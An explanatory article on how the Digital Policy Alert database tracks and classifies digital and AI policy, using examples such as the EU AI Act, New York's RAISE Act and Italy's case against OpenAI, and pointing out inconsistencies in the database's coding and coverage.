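# How the Digital Policy Alert Tracks and Classifies Digital and AI Policy

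## Why the tracker was built and what it covers

The Digital Policy Alert is a free public database of how governments regulate the digital economy. It tracks the bills they debate, the laws and orders they adopt, and the companies they investigate. It covers rules on artificial intelligence (AI), personal data, online content, competition, taxation and other fields. The St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity Through Trade, a Swiss non-profit foundation, has run it publicly since April 2021. Johannes Fritz, the foundation's chief executive, directs the tracker, and Tommaso Giardini is its associate director. The Digital Policy Alert team says on its website that the database covers more than 50 jurisdictions and is the first of its kind that is both public and independent.

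Each Digital Policy Alert entry follows one policy change, meaning one regulatory element of one law or decision, through a series of dated events. The entry for the data protection rules in Vietnam's Law on Digital Technology Industry, for example, lists a public consultation from July to September 2024, deliberation from October, adoption on 14 June 2025 and entry into force on 1 January 2026.

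### The Global Trade Alert and the gap beside it

The tracker's older sister project, the Global Trade Alert, began in June 2009 at the University of St. Gallen. It records government measures that favour domestic firms over foreign ones, such as tariffs, subsidies, export bans and purchasing rules, as well as measures that undo such advantages. Its records start in November 2008, when the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, pledged to refrain from protectionism during the financial crisis. The project was meant partly to check whether they kept that pledge. In 2016 the International Monetary Fund judged its coverage of such measures the most comprehensive available, according to the University of St. Gallen's *29th Global Trade Alert*.

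The university, the Max Schmidheiny Foundation and the trade economist Simon Evenett set up the endowment to give this project more stable funding. *Emergent Digital Fragmentation* (Evenett and Fritz, 2022) explains that they also wanted to apply its trade expertise and programming skill to other subjects. The report dates the founding to November 2021. This is evidently a mistake, because the same chapter says the Global Trade Alert moved into the endowment in January 2021, and the World Economic Forum's profile, *St. Gallen Endowment for Prosperity through Trade*, gives the founding year as 2020.

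The Digital Policy Alert was built because nobody else was tracking digital regulation, and no international organisation had a mandate to do so. In the World Economic Forum's *How to improve digital economy regulation through increased transparency* (2021), the tracker's founders complained that law firms often monitor policy only as marketing, that good practice therefore goes unnoticed, and that small companies struggle with the cost of complying with badly designed rules. Evenett and Fritz argued that the gap existed because collecting this kind of data takes years and spans many areas of law, academics get little career reward for it, officials at international organisations prefer quick results, and many governments refuse to cooperate.

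### The design argument of March 2021

Shortly before the launch, Evenett and Fritz (2021), in *Mapping Policies Affecting Digital Trade*, set out how such a record should work. They wanted a "mapping", in which analysts use a fixed method to add the same kinds of facts about every measure. This provides more information than a list of laws, and it doesn't require analysts to assume how much each measure matters, as they must to produce an index score.

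Evenett and Fritz began by examining three existing inventories. The first was the Digital Services Trade Restrictiveness Index of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The index scored and weighted evidence about 37 types of measure. They extracted 143 measures from 2010 to 2020 and found that five-sixths of them fell into four types. Some entries did not even give the year of implementation. The index is still in use. The OECD's *Reforming the domestic regulatory environment affecting digital trade* gives 2024 scores of 0.04 for the Philippines and 0.54 for Laos, with higher scores indicating more restrictive rules.

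The Digital Trade Estimates, by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, were larger, with 64 jurisdictions, 13 types of measure and over 1,700 entries by December 2017. They too fed an index, which runs from zero (fully open) to one (virtually closed), according to ECIPE's *Digital Trade Estimates Project*. As far as Evenett and Fritz knew in 2021, ECIPE had stopped updating the data.

The National Trade Estimates are annual reports in which the US Trade Representative lists foreign obstacles to American business. In the editions for 2015 to 2020, Evenett and Fritz found 116 relevant digital entries concerning 40 governments. They read the list as largely a record of complaints by influential American companies. It also omits the United States' own barriers.

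Rules on data were the most common kind of measure in all three inventories. However, foreign investment rules and limits on access to content were more prominent in the American reports than in ECIPE's data, while competition measures made up a larger share of the OECD's. An official trying to identify where the problems were would therefore have reached different conclusions depending on which inventory they used.

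Evenett and Fritz traced part of the problem to what they called a form-based approach. The compilers of all three decided in advance which policy instruments to look for, so they would miss new kinds. Worse, a government that wants to shield local firms from foreign rivals can pick an instrument that nobody is monitoring. Evenett and Fritz concede in a footnote that the objection is weaker against the American report, because companies are free to complain about new instruments.

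They proposed instead to sort measures by their attributes, meaning what a measure does and how the government made it. The Global Trade Alert already did this with a single test, which was whether a measure would change the treatment of local firms relative to their direct foreign rivals. For digital policy they proposed four attributes: whether the measure is even-handed between domestic and foreign firms, whether its application is transparent, whether it conforms to international best practice, and whether foreign companies and governments could comment on the draft. Discrimination alone would be too narrow a test, because a rule that treats everyone alike on paper can still hurt a foreign supplier if officials apply it opaquely. Evenett, Fritz and Giardini (2023) later reflected this point in the title *Deterring Digital Trade Without Discrimination*.

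People disagree about what terms such as "best practice" mean, so the paper tries to replace judgement with checks. An analyst would note whether a law cites an accepted international standard or explicitly departs from one, rather than rate the law as good or bad. To assess transparency, she would check each condition in a published definition, such as the one national competition authorities have agreed on.

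The practical part of the proposal is based on the journalist's five Ws, plus a sixth question about reliability. The six questions cover more than 30 items of information per measure. The table lists the main items beside the fields in the tracker's Vietnamese entry.

| Question | What the 2021 paper asked for | What the tracker's entry has |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Title, summary, policy instrument, economic activity; size and direction of the change; firms and products concerned | Title, summary, instrument, economic activity |
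| Where? | Territory of the authority, affected market, affected trading partners | Implementer |
| When? | Dates of announcement, consultation, implementation and removal | Dated events, including consultations |
| Why? | Stated purpose, legal or scientific justification, alignment with international standards | No separate field |
| Who? | Announcing, implementing and reporting agencies, with their level of government | Branch and body of government, implementation level |
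| How reliable? | Reputation of the collector, type of source, official document | Link to an official source |

The tracker thus adopted the descriptive half of the plan but left out most of the evaluative half, and it has no separate field for any of the four attributes. The missing trade information appears in the Global Trade Alert's *Vietnam*, in an entry on the same Vietnamese law that concerns a preference in public purchasing. That entry has fields for affected trading partners, the direction of the trade flow and eligible firms, and lists 45 sectors and 317 products.

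The 2021 paper gives a good reason for the omission. Hardly anyone disputes that an import quota restricts trade, but the effect of a new privacy law on foreign firms can be hard to determine, and Evenett and Fritz doubted that analysts could always judge it.

The tracker still uses lists of forms. The founders named nine areas of law in December 2021. Fritz (2022) counted eleven policy domains in *The state of digital trade barriers and internet fragmentation* the following April, and the website now puts the number at more than a dozen. Fritz and Giardini (2025) updated their statement of method in *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* that February, adding government access to data as a new policy instrument. The list can grow, which answers part of the original objection, but someone still has to notice a new form before it can be added.

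The tracker's largest departure from the full mapping Evenett and Fritz described is that it follows only the flow of policy, meaning new and changing measures. They argued that a full mapping must also cover the stock, meaning the law already in place, and record absences, because a country with no data protection law has in effect made a choice that shapes its market. The tracker starts from 1 January 2020 and excludes any law that was complete by then and has not changed since.

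The 2020 start date is not a strict cutoff, because the team adds the earlier history of laws that were still in progress at the time. The Digital Policy Alert entry for Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act, in force since June 2022, includes a step from May 2019. Older laws also appear in the digests, prose summaries of national rules that the team publishes alongside the database. For example, Buza and Zufferey describe Singapore's data protection act, in force since 2014. But a count of entries mainly measures activity since 2020, so a country that wrote its rules early and hasn't changed them will look inactive compared with one that is still debating a first draft.

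### Which governments, and how much of each

Within that period, the tracker covers all branches of government, including legislation, executive orders, enforcement actions and court decisions with general implications. It follows proposals as well as finished law. Fritz limits the court cases to those with a public party, which excludes ordinary lawsuits between two companies. The tracker also excludes company policies and industry codes that no authority has taken up.

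The tracker at first covered the G20 countries, the members of the European Union (EU) and Switzerland. It had expanded to Southeast Asia by 29 October 2024, when Buza and Scheiwiler (2024) published a digest on Vietnam that drew on the database. In February 2025, Fritz and Giardini announced the addition of eight African countries. The fullest list is in *Introducing the Digital Policy Alert*, slides that Giardini (2025) presented at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2025. It includes the G20, the EU, Switzerland, eight African countries and six members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

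| Group | Countries | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|
| G20 countries | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey, United Kingdom, United States | 19 |
| Other EU members | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden | 24 |
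| Switzerland | Switzerland | 1 |
| Africa | Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda | 8 |
| Southeast Asia | Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam and probably the Philippines; Indonesia already counts under the G20 | 5 or 6 |

The last row is uncertain because Giardini did not name his six Southeast Asian countries. Four are safe to infer from the number of national policy changes on their pages: Singapore (348), Vietnam (260), Thailand (258) and Malaysia (171). There is only indirect evidence for the other two. Studies of the region often group six large digital economies together, and the Tech for Good Institute's *The Evolution of Tech Governance in Southeast Asia-6* (2025) lists them as those four plus Indonesia and the Philippines. If Giardini meant the same six, the total is 57 countries. If he counted six besides Indonesia, it is 58. The European Union,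 which makes its own law, adds one more jurisdiction either way.

No further countries seem to have been announced since July 2025. That leaves out most of the world's states, including New Zealand, Israel, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. It also leaves out five of the eleven members that ASEAN (2026) lists, if the six that Giardini counts include Indonesia.

A country that is not on the list can still have entries, which can mislead users. In June 2026 the Digital Policy Alert's *Activity Tracker*, the search page of the database, showed 34 policy changes for Montenegro, which is not on the list. None of the ten most recent is an act of Montenegro's parliament, government or courts. Three are Council of Europe texts, such as draft guidelines on privacy in large language models. Two come from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and one is the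 end of a World Trade Organization moratorium on customs duties for electronic transmissions. The other four are labelled "UN members" and include a declaration on AI and human rights that a national committee in Qatar adopted with UN bodies.

All ten appear under Montenegro because it belongs to the group that the team entered as implementer. Some of the other 24 may be Montenegrin law, but the total is not evidence that any are.

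Trade agreements have a similar effect. For example, Guatemala's Digital Policy Alert page has an entry on digital services taxes because the country signed an agreement with the United States in January 2026.

Other unlisted places do have national entries. On the Digital Policy Alert page for Colombia, six of the ten latest entries come from a single AI bill, which the government resubmitted to Congress in July 2025. Chile's page includes an AI bill that the lower house passed in October 2025 and a closed competition investigation into Meta. Hong Kong seems closer to regular coverage, since five of the ten latest entries on its page are acts or consultations of its own authorities. Because coverage of unlisted places is patchy, readers can infer very little about the law there from an empty search result.

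The banner on the search page is no help here. In June 2026 it still named only the G20, EU members and Switzerland.

The tracker's coverage of subnational law is less clear. Every entry has a field for the implementation level, so the tracker can record state, provincial and city measures, and the team certainly pays attention to US states. Fritz noted in April 2022 that four of them had enacted comprehensive data protection laws since January 2021, and he pointed to many state and federal bills on whether platforms are responsible for what their users post. But the team doesn't commit to covering all fifty states, let alone Canadian provinces or German Länder, in either the 2022 description of the tracker or Giardini's slides. A state bill that is missing from the tracker may therefore still exist.

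### A comparison with the American list

One published exercise gives some idea of how complete the database was in its first year. In April 2022, Fritz compared it with that year's US National Trade Estimates, which mentioned more than 200 digital trade barriers. For comparability, he counted only binding measures that G20 countries, EU members or Switzerland had adopted or implemented since January 2021. This left 64 barriers in 23 jurisdictions from the US report and 258 in 38 jurisdictions from the tracker.

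US authorities were responsible for 50 of the 258, and the American report excludes these by design. Without them, the tracker still had 208, more than three times as many as the American report. Fritz also counted almost 300 entries in the tracker that had advanced since January 2021 but had not concluded. The American report hardly covers such entries because it is mostly backward-looking.

The ratio probably overstates the tracker's advantage. Each entry covers one element of a law, so a single law can produce several entries, as the Colombian bill does. Fritz gives no criterion for what makes an entry a "barrier", a label that he and Evenett had criticised a year earlier as too loose. More importantly, according to a footnote, the team used official sources to cross-check its database against the American report before publishing. The comparison is good evidence that the American list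 was incomplete, at least for these countries. It is a weaker test of the tracker, because Fritz does not report how many of the 64 barriers his team had recorded before the cross-check.

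## How a law is divided and classified

Before the tracker's analysts classify a law, they divide it into the separate things it does, such as making companies test a product or setting up a regulator. For example, a Chinese customs policy of February 2026 gives tax relief on goods that firms sell abroad online and buyers then return. The Digital Policy Alert has two entries for it, one for the import tariff and one for the export tariff.

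### Who acts and what the rule does

Fritz and Giardini call the classification a "two-pronged taxonomy" in the summary of their handbook. One prong identifies the authority behind a change, and the other describes its substance. The summary doesn't define the individual fields, so the meanings in this table are reconstructed from how analysts fill them in.

| Half | Field | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
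| Who acts | Implementer | Government or international group to which the team attributes the change | China, European Union, UN members |
| Who acts | Implementation level | Level of government at which the rule operates | Subnational, national, supranational |
| Who acts | Government branch | Branch responsible for the event | Legislature, executive |
| Who acts | Government body | Type of institution within that branch | Parliament, central government |
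| What the rule does | Policy area | Broad field of regulation | Data governance, competition |
| What the rule does | Policy instrument | Specific kind of rule within the area | Testing requirement, export ban |
| What the rule does | Economic activity | Kind of business that the rule targets | Semiconductors, search service provider |

The branch and body can differ from one event to the next, such as when a bill moves from a ministry to parliament. The Digital Policy Alert's page on the EU AI Act's obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models shows both beside the event, along with an event type, in this case "law". Other event types are orders, treaties, declarations and "outlines", apparently the label for guidelines and similar documents. Distinguishing these types is useful because the tracker includes many non-binding texts, such as a UNICEF statement on AI-generated sexualised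 images of children. The tracker's taxation page also has a filter that separates binding policies from non-binding ones.

The implementer field is harder to interpret. In February 2026 the United States and Indonesia signed a trade agreement in which Indonesia promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The Digital Policy Alert entry on that promise names both countries as implementers, although only Indonesia made it. An entry on a planned American agreement with Bangladesh does the same. The page on general-purpose AI models lists all 27 EU member states, probably because the site expands the EU into its members, much as it put international texts under Montenegro. The field therefore shows which governments a measure involves, but a user has to read the entry to learn which of them made the rule and which must follow it.

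An entry can also list several economic activities. The entry for California's AI Transparency Act lists five, including search services, online advertising and AI development. The law also covers makers of cameras and other recording devices, but none of the five activities fits them. Rules that apply to business in general, such as a broad import surcharge, get the label "cross-cutting".

### The policy areas

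Ten policy areas appear in the tracker's records. Most of the examples below come from the Digital Policy Alert's lists of international and trade measures. The instruments given for competition and taxation are probable ones, based on entries about the EU's Digital Markets Act and digital services taxes, and their exact labels may differ.

| Policy area | Example instrument | Example measure |
|---|---|---|
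| Data governance | Data protection regulation | Council of Europe draft guidelines on privacy in large language models |
| Content moderation | Content moderation regulation | Council of Europe recommendation on online safety |
| Competition | Merger notification requirement (probable) | Duties of large platforms under the Digital Markets Act |
| Consumer protection | User identification requirement | Financial Action Task Force list of countries under increased monitoring |
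| Taxation | Digital services tax (probable) | Provision in the agreement between Guatemala and the United States |
| International trade | Export ban | Chinese order against 20 Japanese entities |
| Public procurement | Public procurement access | UN resolution on military uses of AI |
| Design and testing standards | Testing requirement | New York's RAISE Act on frontier AI models |
| Authorisation, registration and licensing | Operational license requirement | Financial Action Task Force update on crypto assets |
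| Other operating conditions | Organisational requirement | Duties of AI companies under the EU's AI Act |

The handbook's summary adds intellectual property, which makes eleven. The Digital Policy Alert team says there are more than a dozen, so there must be at least two others.

Measures that look alike can have different instruments. On 24 February 2026, China's commerce ministry issued two announcements, each naming 20 Japanese entities. The first forbids exporters to sell the entities it names dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with possible military uses. The second puts sales to the entities it names under closer scrutiny because the ministry could not verify who would use the goods, or for what. The Digital Policy Alert classifies the first as an export ban and the second as an export licensing requirement.

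The area assigned to a rule depends more on how the rule works than on its subject. The Financial Action Task Force's monitoring list is about money laundering, but it counts as consumer protection, presumably because payment companies have to verify their customers' identities. The UN resolution on military AI counts as public procurement, a category that few people researching military AI would think to check.

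The headings on the site's overview of available data differ from the database's categories. The overview lists customs duties on digitally delivered goods and services under "Taxation of the Digital Economy", while the database puts customs duties on electronic transmissions under international trade.

### Where AI goes

The records have no policy area called "AI Governance", although the same overview lists it as a category of data. The overview's other headings include "Enforcement Actions" and "International Cooperation", so it is a guide to the contents, not the taxonomy. The practice has not changed recently. The Digital Policy Alert classifies the Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation, the amendments to the AI Act that the European Parliament passed in June 2026, under the policy area "Design and testing standards".

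AI appears instead as an economic activity, "ML and AI development" (ML stands for machine learning), and as the subject of one instrument, "Artificial Intelligence authority governance", within design and testing standards. The instrument's name suggests rules about regulators, and analysts do use it for the EU's new AI Board. They also use it for HUDERIA, a Council of Europe method for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, and for the declaration on AI and human rights from Qatar. The instrument seems to have become the default for general AI policy.

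The activity tag is a better way to find AI rules than the policy area. According to the Digital Policy Alert, six of the ten latest entries for Montenegro in June 2026 had the AI tag. Three of the six were under design and testing standards, the policy area that looks closest to AI. A search of that area alone would have missed the other three, one each under data governance, content moderation and public procurement.

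Charts by policy area may not show AI separately. On one country page from early 2025, the Digital Policy Alert's chart names competition, content moderation, data governance, licensing and taxation, and groups everything else as "Other". A testing rule for AI would be counted under "Other".

The team has a separate, more detailed taxonomy, set out in *Handbook for the Mapping of AI Rules* (Fritz and Giardini, 2024), which distinguishes 80 regulatory tools and matches them to the OECD's principles for AI. Fritz and Giardini wanted a common vocabulary because lawmakers in different legal traditions often give the same requirement different names. Analysts in this project tag passages within the legal texts, and a free online tool called CLaiRK uses the tags to find corresponding passages in different countries' rules. The tracker is less detailed. Its instrument field can show that a law contains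 a design requirement, but users have to read the description or the law itself to learn what the design must achieve.

### The EU AI Act in at least nine parts

The EU's AI Act is a good test of the method because it contains many kinds of rules. It bans some uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Parliament passed the Act in a single vote on 13 March 2024, and the Digital Policy Alert has eight entries for that vote, covering monitoring after deployment, testing, two sets of design rules, registration, banned practices, general obligations for providers, and the new AI authorities. The obligations for general-purpose models have their own policy change, which starts only in August 2025, so the Act has at least nine policy changes in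 total.

The classification is clear for seven parts of the Act: the design requirement, the testing requirement, the provisions establishing a European Artificial Intelligence Board, the conformity assessment and business registration requirement, the data protection measures, the organisational requirement, and the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models.

| Part of the Act | Policy area | Policy instrument |
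|---|---|---|
| Design of high-risk systems, including human oversight | Design and testing standards | Design requirement |
| Testing of high-risk systems | Design and testing standards | Testing requirement |
| AI Board, AI Office and supervised trials of new systems | Design and testing standards | Artificial Intelligence authority governance |
| Conformity assessment (a check that a system meets the rules) and registration | Authorisation, registration and licensing | Business registration requirement |
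| Quality of training and testing data | Data governance | Data protection regulation |
| AI literacy, quality management and similar duties | Other operating conditions | Organisational requirement |
| Obligations for general-purpose models | Other operating conditions | Local operations requirement |

This division lets a company follow the duty that concerns it, which may take effect years before or after the rest of the Act. It also lets a researcher compare laws. A search for design requirements on AI developers returns the EU Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence and the California AI Transparency Act. The EU and Vietnamese entries both describe a duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form. If the tracker listed only whole laws, the researcher would have to find that clause in each text herself.

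The drawback is that no single policy area contains the whole Act. A user who filters by design and testing standards finds the tests and the AI Board but misses registration, training data, AI literacy and the obligations for general-purpose models. A privacy lawyer who looks only at data governance may see only one of the Act's nine parts.

Filtering by "ML and AI development" returns all seven parts in the table, but the tag describes only some of the businesses with duties under the Act. The organisational requirements also apply to "deployers", the companies and public bodies that use AI systems. A bank that uses AI to assess loans would not find these requirements if it searched the tracker for rules on financial services.

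The parts also overlap. The entry on organisational requirements includes duties under Article 53, which apply from 2 August 2025. Article 53 concerns providers of general-purpose models, and the team records their obligations separately, with the same starting date, as a "local operations requirement". That label is puzzling because, although providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, many of the Act's requirements for providers concern technical documentation and copyright, wherever they are based. The data protection entry is also broader than its label. Its description includes the bans on social scoring and behavioural manipulation, which have their own entry.

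The Digital Omnibus amends the Act and has its own policy changes, also divided by instrument, which show its progress through the EU institutions. Its effects appear in the entries for the original Act, where many of the design rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 or August 2028. A user who wants to know why the dates moved needs to read both sets of entries.

### The "Concerns" tag

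Some entries also have a field called "Concerns", which the handbook's summary doesn't mention. In the Digital Policy Alert entry for the design rules in Vietnam's AI law, this field lists human oversight, safety and transparency. Judging by this example, the field shows the public interests that a rule is supposed to serve. That would partly answer the "Why?" in the 2021 plan.

The EU Act's design entry has the same three values, while its registration entry has only "Safety". So a researcher could use the tag to narrow a long list of design requirements to those about human oversight, which isn't possible using the instrument alone.

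So far, though, the tag has been applied too inconsistently for a systematic search. An older version of the EU design entry lacks it, which suggests that the team introduced it later. But the EU entries on organisational duties and AI authorities lack it even in versions that include the 2026 amendments, so age doesn't explain all the gaps. The entry for California's AI Transparency Act has no "Transparency" tag either.

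### How consistent the coding is

Two American state laws show a weakness in how the Digital Policy Alert records who acts. In October 2025, the governor of California signed the AI Transparency Act, and the tracker attributes the signature to the executive branch, with "central government" as the body. In December, the governor of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, but the tracker attributes that signature to the legislature, with "parliament" as the body.

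The handbook's summary gives no rule for coding the two cases differently. Either choice is defensible on its own, since a governor's signature is the executive's part in making a statute, but the field is supposed to identify who acted, which favours California's coding. As coded, a count of executive actions on AI would include one governor and omit the other. "Central government" is also an odd label for a state governor's office, so users need to read it together with the implementation level, which both entries correctly give as subnational.

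The branch recorded for a law taking effect also varies. The EU's Artificial Intelligence authority governance provisions became applicable on 2 August 2025, and the Digital Policy Alert lists the executive as the branch for that event. It lists the legislature for a later event in the same policy change, the implementation of the provisions establishing the AI Board on 2 August 2026.

Here a change of practice could plausibly explain the difference. The web addresses contain entry numbers, which seem to rise over time. The entry that attributes the event to the legislature is number 21374, not far above those for the Council's adoption of the Act in May 2024. The one that attributes it to the executive is number 42414, above an entry for a vote in June 2026, so the team evidently added it long after the event. The entries for Vietnam's AI law and the general-purpose obligations are also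 relatively recent, and both attribute the start of the rules to the executive. Analysts may have settled on that coding without updating older entries. A change of practice can't explain the coding of the two governors, however, because New York's signature came two months after California's.

Reclassification probably also explains why design requirements appear under two policy areas. The Digital Policy Alert lists the design requirement for Annex III systems, the high-risk uses named in an annex to the EU Act, under "Authorisation, registration and licensing", but lists the Council's adoption of the same requirement under "Design and testing standards". The two entries' timelines match from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to August 2024, but only the second includes the dates from the 2026 amendments. They are almost certainly older and newer versions of one policy change, which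 the team reclassified between versions. The newer area matches that of the Californian and Vietnamese entries. The organisational entry seems to have changed as well, since its web address still refers to monitoring requirements. Researchers who compare old and new downloads could mistake such corrections for changes in policy.

Analysts also differ in how finely they divide a law. The entry for New York's RAISE Act has a single instrument, "Testing requirement", but its description covers the whole Act, including written safety protocols and the disclosure of incidents within 72 hours. The team classified the EU Act's comparable duties on companies under a separate organisational requirement. The RAISE Act may have other entries, but this one doesn't mention any. Someone who searched only for organisational requirements on AI developers could find the European duties, miss this entry and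 wrongly conclude that New York had no such duties.

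## How a policy is followed from proposal to enforcement

The tracker's analysts give each dated event in a policy change a status. The search page shows each policy change with the status of its latest event. Fritz and Giardini call this the "policy lifecycle approach" in the summary of their handbook.

The testing requirement in the EU's AI Act is a typical case. As of May 2026, the Digital Policy Alert's timeline for it began with the Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021. The status stayed at "under deliberation" for just over three years, through the Council's first position, a committee stage, Parliament's own position and a provisional deal between the two institutions. Parliament's final vote on 13 March 2024 didn't change the status, because the Council still had to approve the text. When the Council approved it on 21 May, the status changed to "adopted". It changed to "in grace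 period" on 1 August 2024 and was to change to "in force" once companies had to comply.

The tracker's use of "in force" differs from legal usage. The tracker uses the term for the dates on which duties start to apply, while the Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives an earlier date, 1 August 2024, as the day the Act entered into force. All five dates that the two timelines share for the period up to August 2024 match to the day.

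The tracker's records use at least nine statuses, and there may be others, for instance for bills that fail. The meanings below come from comparing entries.

| Status | What leads to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In consultation | An authority asks for comments | Vietnam's digital technology law, July 2024 |
| Under deliberation | A government proposes a rule, a consultation closes, or one of several lawmaking bodies votes | AI Act, until May 2024 |
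| Adopted | The last body whose approval is necessary gives it | AI Act, 21 May 2024 |
| In grace period | The law exists but the duty does not apply yet | AI Act testing rules, from August 2024 |
| In force | A duty starts to apply, or an authority's decision takes effect | EU fine against Apple, March 2024 |
| Revoked | A rule ends | World Trade Organization moratorium on customs duties, March 2026 |
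| Under investigation | An authority examines a company's conduct | Italian case against OpenAI, March 2023 |
| Under appeal | A company challenges a decision in court | Apple's challenge to the EU fine, May 2024 |
| Concluded | An authority closes a case | Last event in the same Apple entry, November 2024 |

"Revoked" also covers measures that end without any government revoking them. The trade moratorium, for example, lapsed because a ministerial conference ended without consensus on extending it.

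### Kinds of act, and texts that bind nobody

The search page also labels the latest event with a kind of act and a step. The label was "outline drafting" when a Council of Europe committee released revised draft guidelines on privacy in large language models in May 2026. It was "outline adoption" when the Council of Europe approved a model that supplements its HUDERIA method in February 2026, and "treaty termination" when the trade moratorium ended.

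In his July 2025 slides, Giardini sorted competition policy into four kinds: laws, orders, outlines and investigations. The search page adds treaties and declarations, and the Digital Policy Alert also has labels for inquiries and civil lawsuits. These labels can be imprecise. In May 2024, France's Council of State, an administrative court, refused to suspend a government order banning TikTok in New Caledonia. The Digital Policy Alert labels this a "civil lawsuit ruling", although the case was about an act of government.

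The kind of act, rather than the status, shows whether a policy is binding. The status "adopted" applies both to the AI Act after the Council's vote and to a UNICEF statement. Of the ten latest policy changes that the Digital Policy Alert showed for Montenegro in June 2026, eight had the status "adopted", but none of these was a new law. Five were declarations and three were outlines.

A declaration usually stays at "adopted" because it contains no duty that could later take effect, while a statute normally moves on to a later status. This difference helps tell them apart only in older entries, because a law that parliament passed last week has the same "adopted" status as a UN resolution.

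The threshold for "adopted" also varies. The tracker marked a resolution on military AI as adopted when a committee of the UN General Assembly approved it on 6 November 2024, although such committees send their texts to the full Assembly for a final vote. The resolution was still under deliberation by the standard the team applied to the European Parliament's vote.

### From investigation to annulled fine

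Enforcement cases have the same kind of timeline. The Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* follows one case from 2023 to 2026. On 30 March 2023, the Italian authority issued an order blocking ChatGPT, and the case became "under investigation". On 11 April, the authority announced that it would suspend the order. The status changed to "in force" on 28 April, when ChatGPT returned to Italy. It went back to "under investigation" in January 2024, when the authority sent OpenAI a notice of objection.

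The Digital Policy Alert's *Announced ruling in Italian Data Protection Authority investigation into OpenAI* describes the decision that followed. The authority found, among other things, that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training its models on personal data, had failed to report a data breach and did not check users' ages. It fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It also sent the case documents to its Irish counterpart, because OpenAI had opened its European headquarters in Ireland during the investigation. Any action the Irish authority takes on them would fall outside the Italian timeline.

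The tracker dates this event 20 December 2024, when the authority published the decision, but the decision is dated 2 November. A researcher using the tracker's date to measure how long the investigation took would overestimate by almost seven weeks.

According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), on 21 March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the decision imposing the fine, and on 18 March 2026 it annulled the decision. The tracker has an event for the annulment but none for the suspension. For almost a year, the latest event in the timeline was therefore a fine marked "in force", even though the court had suspended it.

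The annulment also has the status "in force". This presumably refers to the court's judgment, which had taken effect, but a user searching for privacy decisions in force would find the annulment among them and have to read its title to learn that the fine no longer applies. The status also does not show why the authority lost. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged infringements.

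The team had more precise statuses available. The Digital Policy Alert's *Issued European Commission ruling in the investigation into Apple's App Store rules* lists a fine of more than €1.8 billion as "in force" from 4 March 2024 and "under appeal" from 16 May, when Apple went to the EU's General Court. It then lists the case as "concluded" from 22 November 2024, when the Commission announced that it was closing an investigation. That announcement probably concerned a related inquiry, because the Commission had already decided this case in March. In any event, the Commission cannot end an appeal by closing an investigation, so "concluded" is not evidence of what happened to the fine.

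This entry and the Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission fined Apple EUR 500 million* both start with the Commission opening an investigation, and both give that event the status "under deliberation". The status changes to "under investigation" only when the Commission sets out its objections or preliminary findings, which took ten months in the older case. The Italian case was "under investigation" from its first event. A search for open investigations therefore needs to include both statuses.

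### The RAISE Act's two starting dates

New York's RAISE Act is a harder case because lawmakers changed it after the governor signed it. The Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force (SB 6953B/AB 6453A)* lists five events.

| Date | Status | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March 2025 | Under deliberation | Introduction |
| 12 June 2025 | Under deliberation | Passage by the legislature |
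| 9 December 2025 | Adopted | Probably delivery to the governor |
| 19 December 2025 | Adopted | Governor's signature |
| 19 March 2026 | In force | Entry into force |

The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) confirms the signature date. The last date comes from the text Governor Kathy Hochul signed, under which the Act would take effect 90 days after becoming law.

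But Hochul had signed on the understanding that the text would change. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and said she had agreed on clarifications with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* shows that the amending bill passed the Assembly on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the law firm Davis Polk's *New York joins California* also reports.

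The 90 days ran out eight days before Hochul signed the amendment, so the original Act may technically have taken effect for about a week. The tracker's date could be right in that narrow sense, but it is about nine months too early for a company that wants to know when it must comply. In June 2026, more than two months after Hochul signed the amendment, the timeline still ended on 19 March. The team may have recorded the amendment as a separate policy change, but nothing in this timeline points to it.

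The Digital Policy Alert's entry for the December signature also gives the wrong maximum penalty, listing it as 15% of computing costs or $10,000 per affected employee. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum before the amendment at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The tracker's figures match neither version and probably come from an earlier draft of the bill.

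The amendment also changed who must comply. Large developers, which have the heaviest duties, are now defined by annual revenue of more than $500 million instead of by computing power. The date, the penalties and the definition of a large developer had all changed since the signature, but readers could not tell from the status "adopted" that lawmakers still had changes to make.

### Events that have not happened yet

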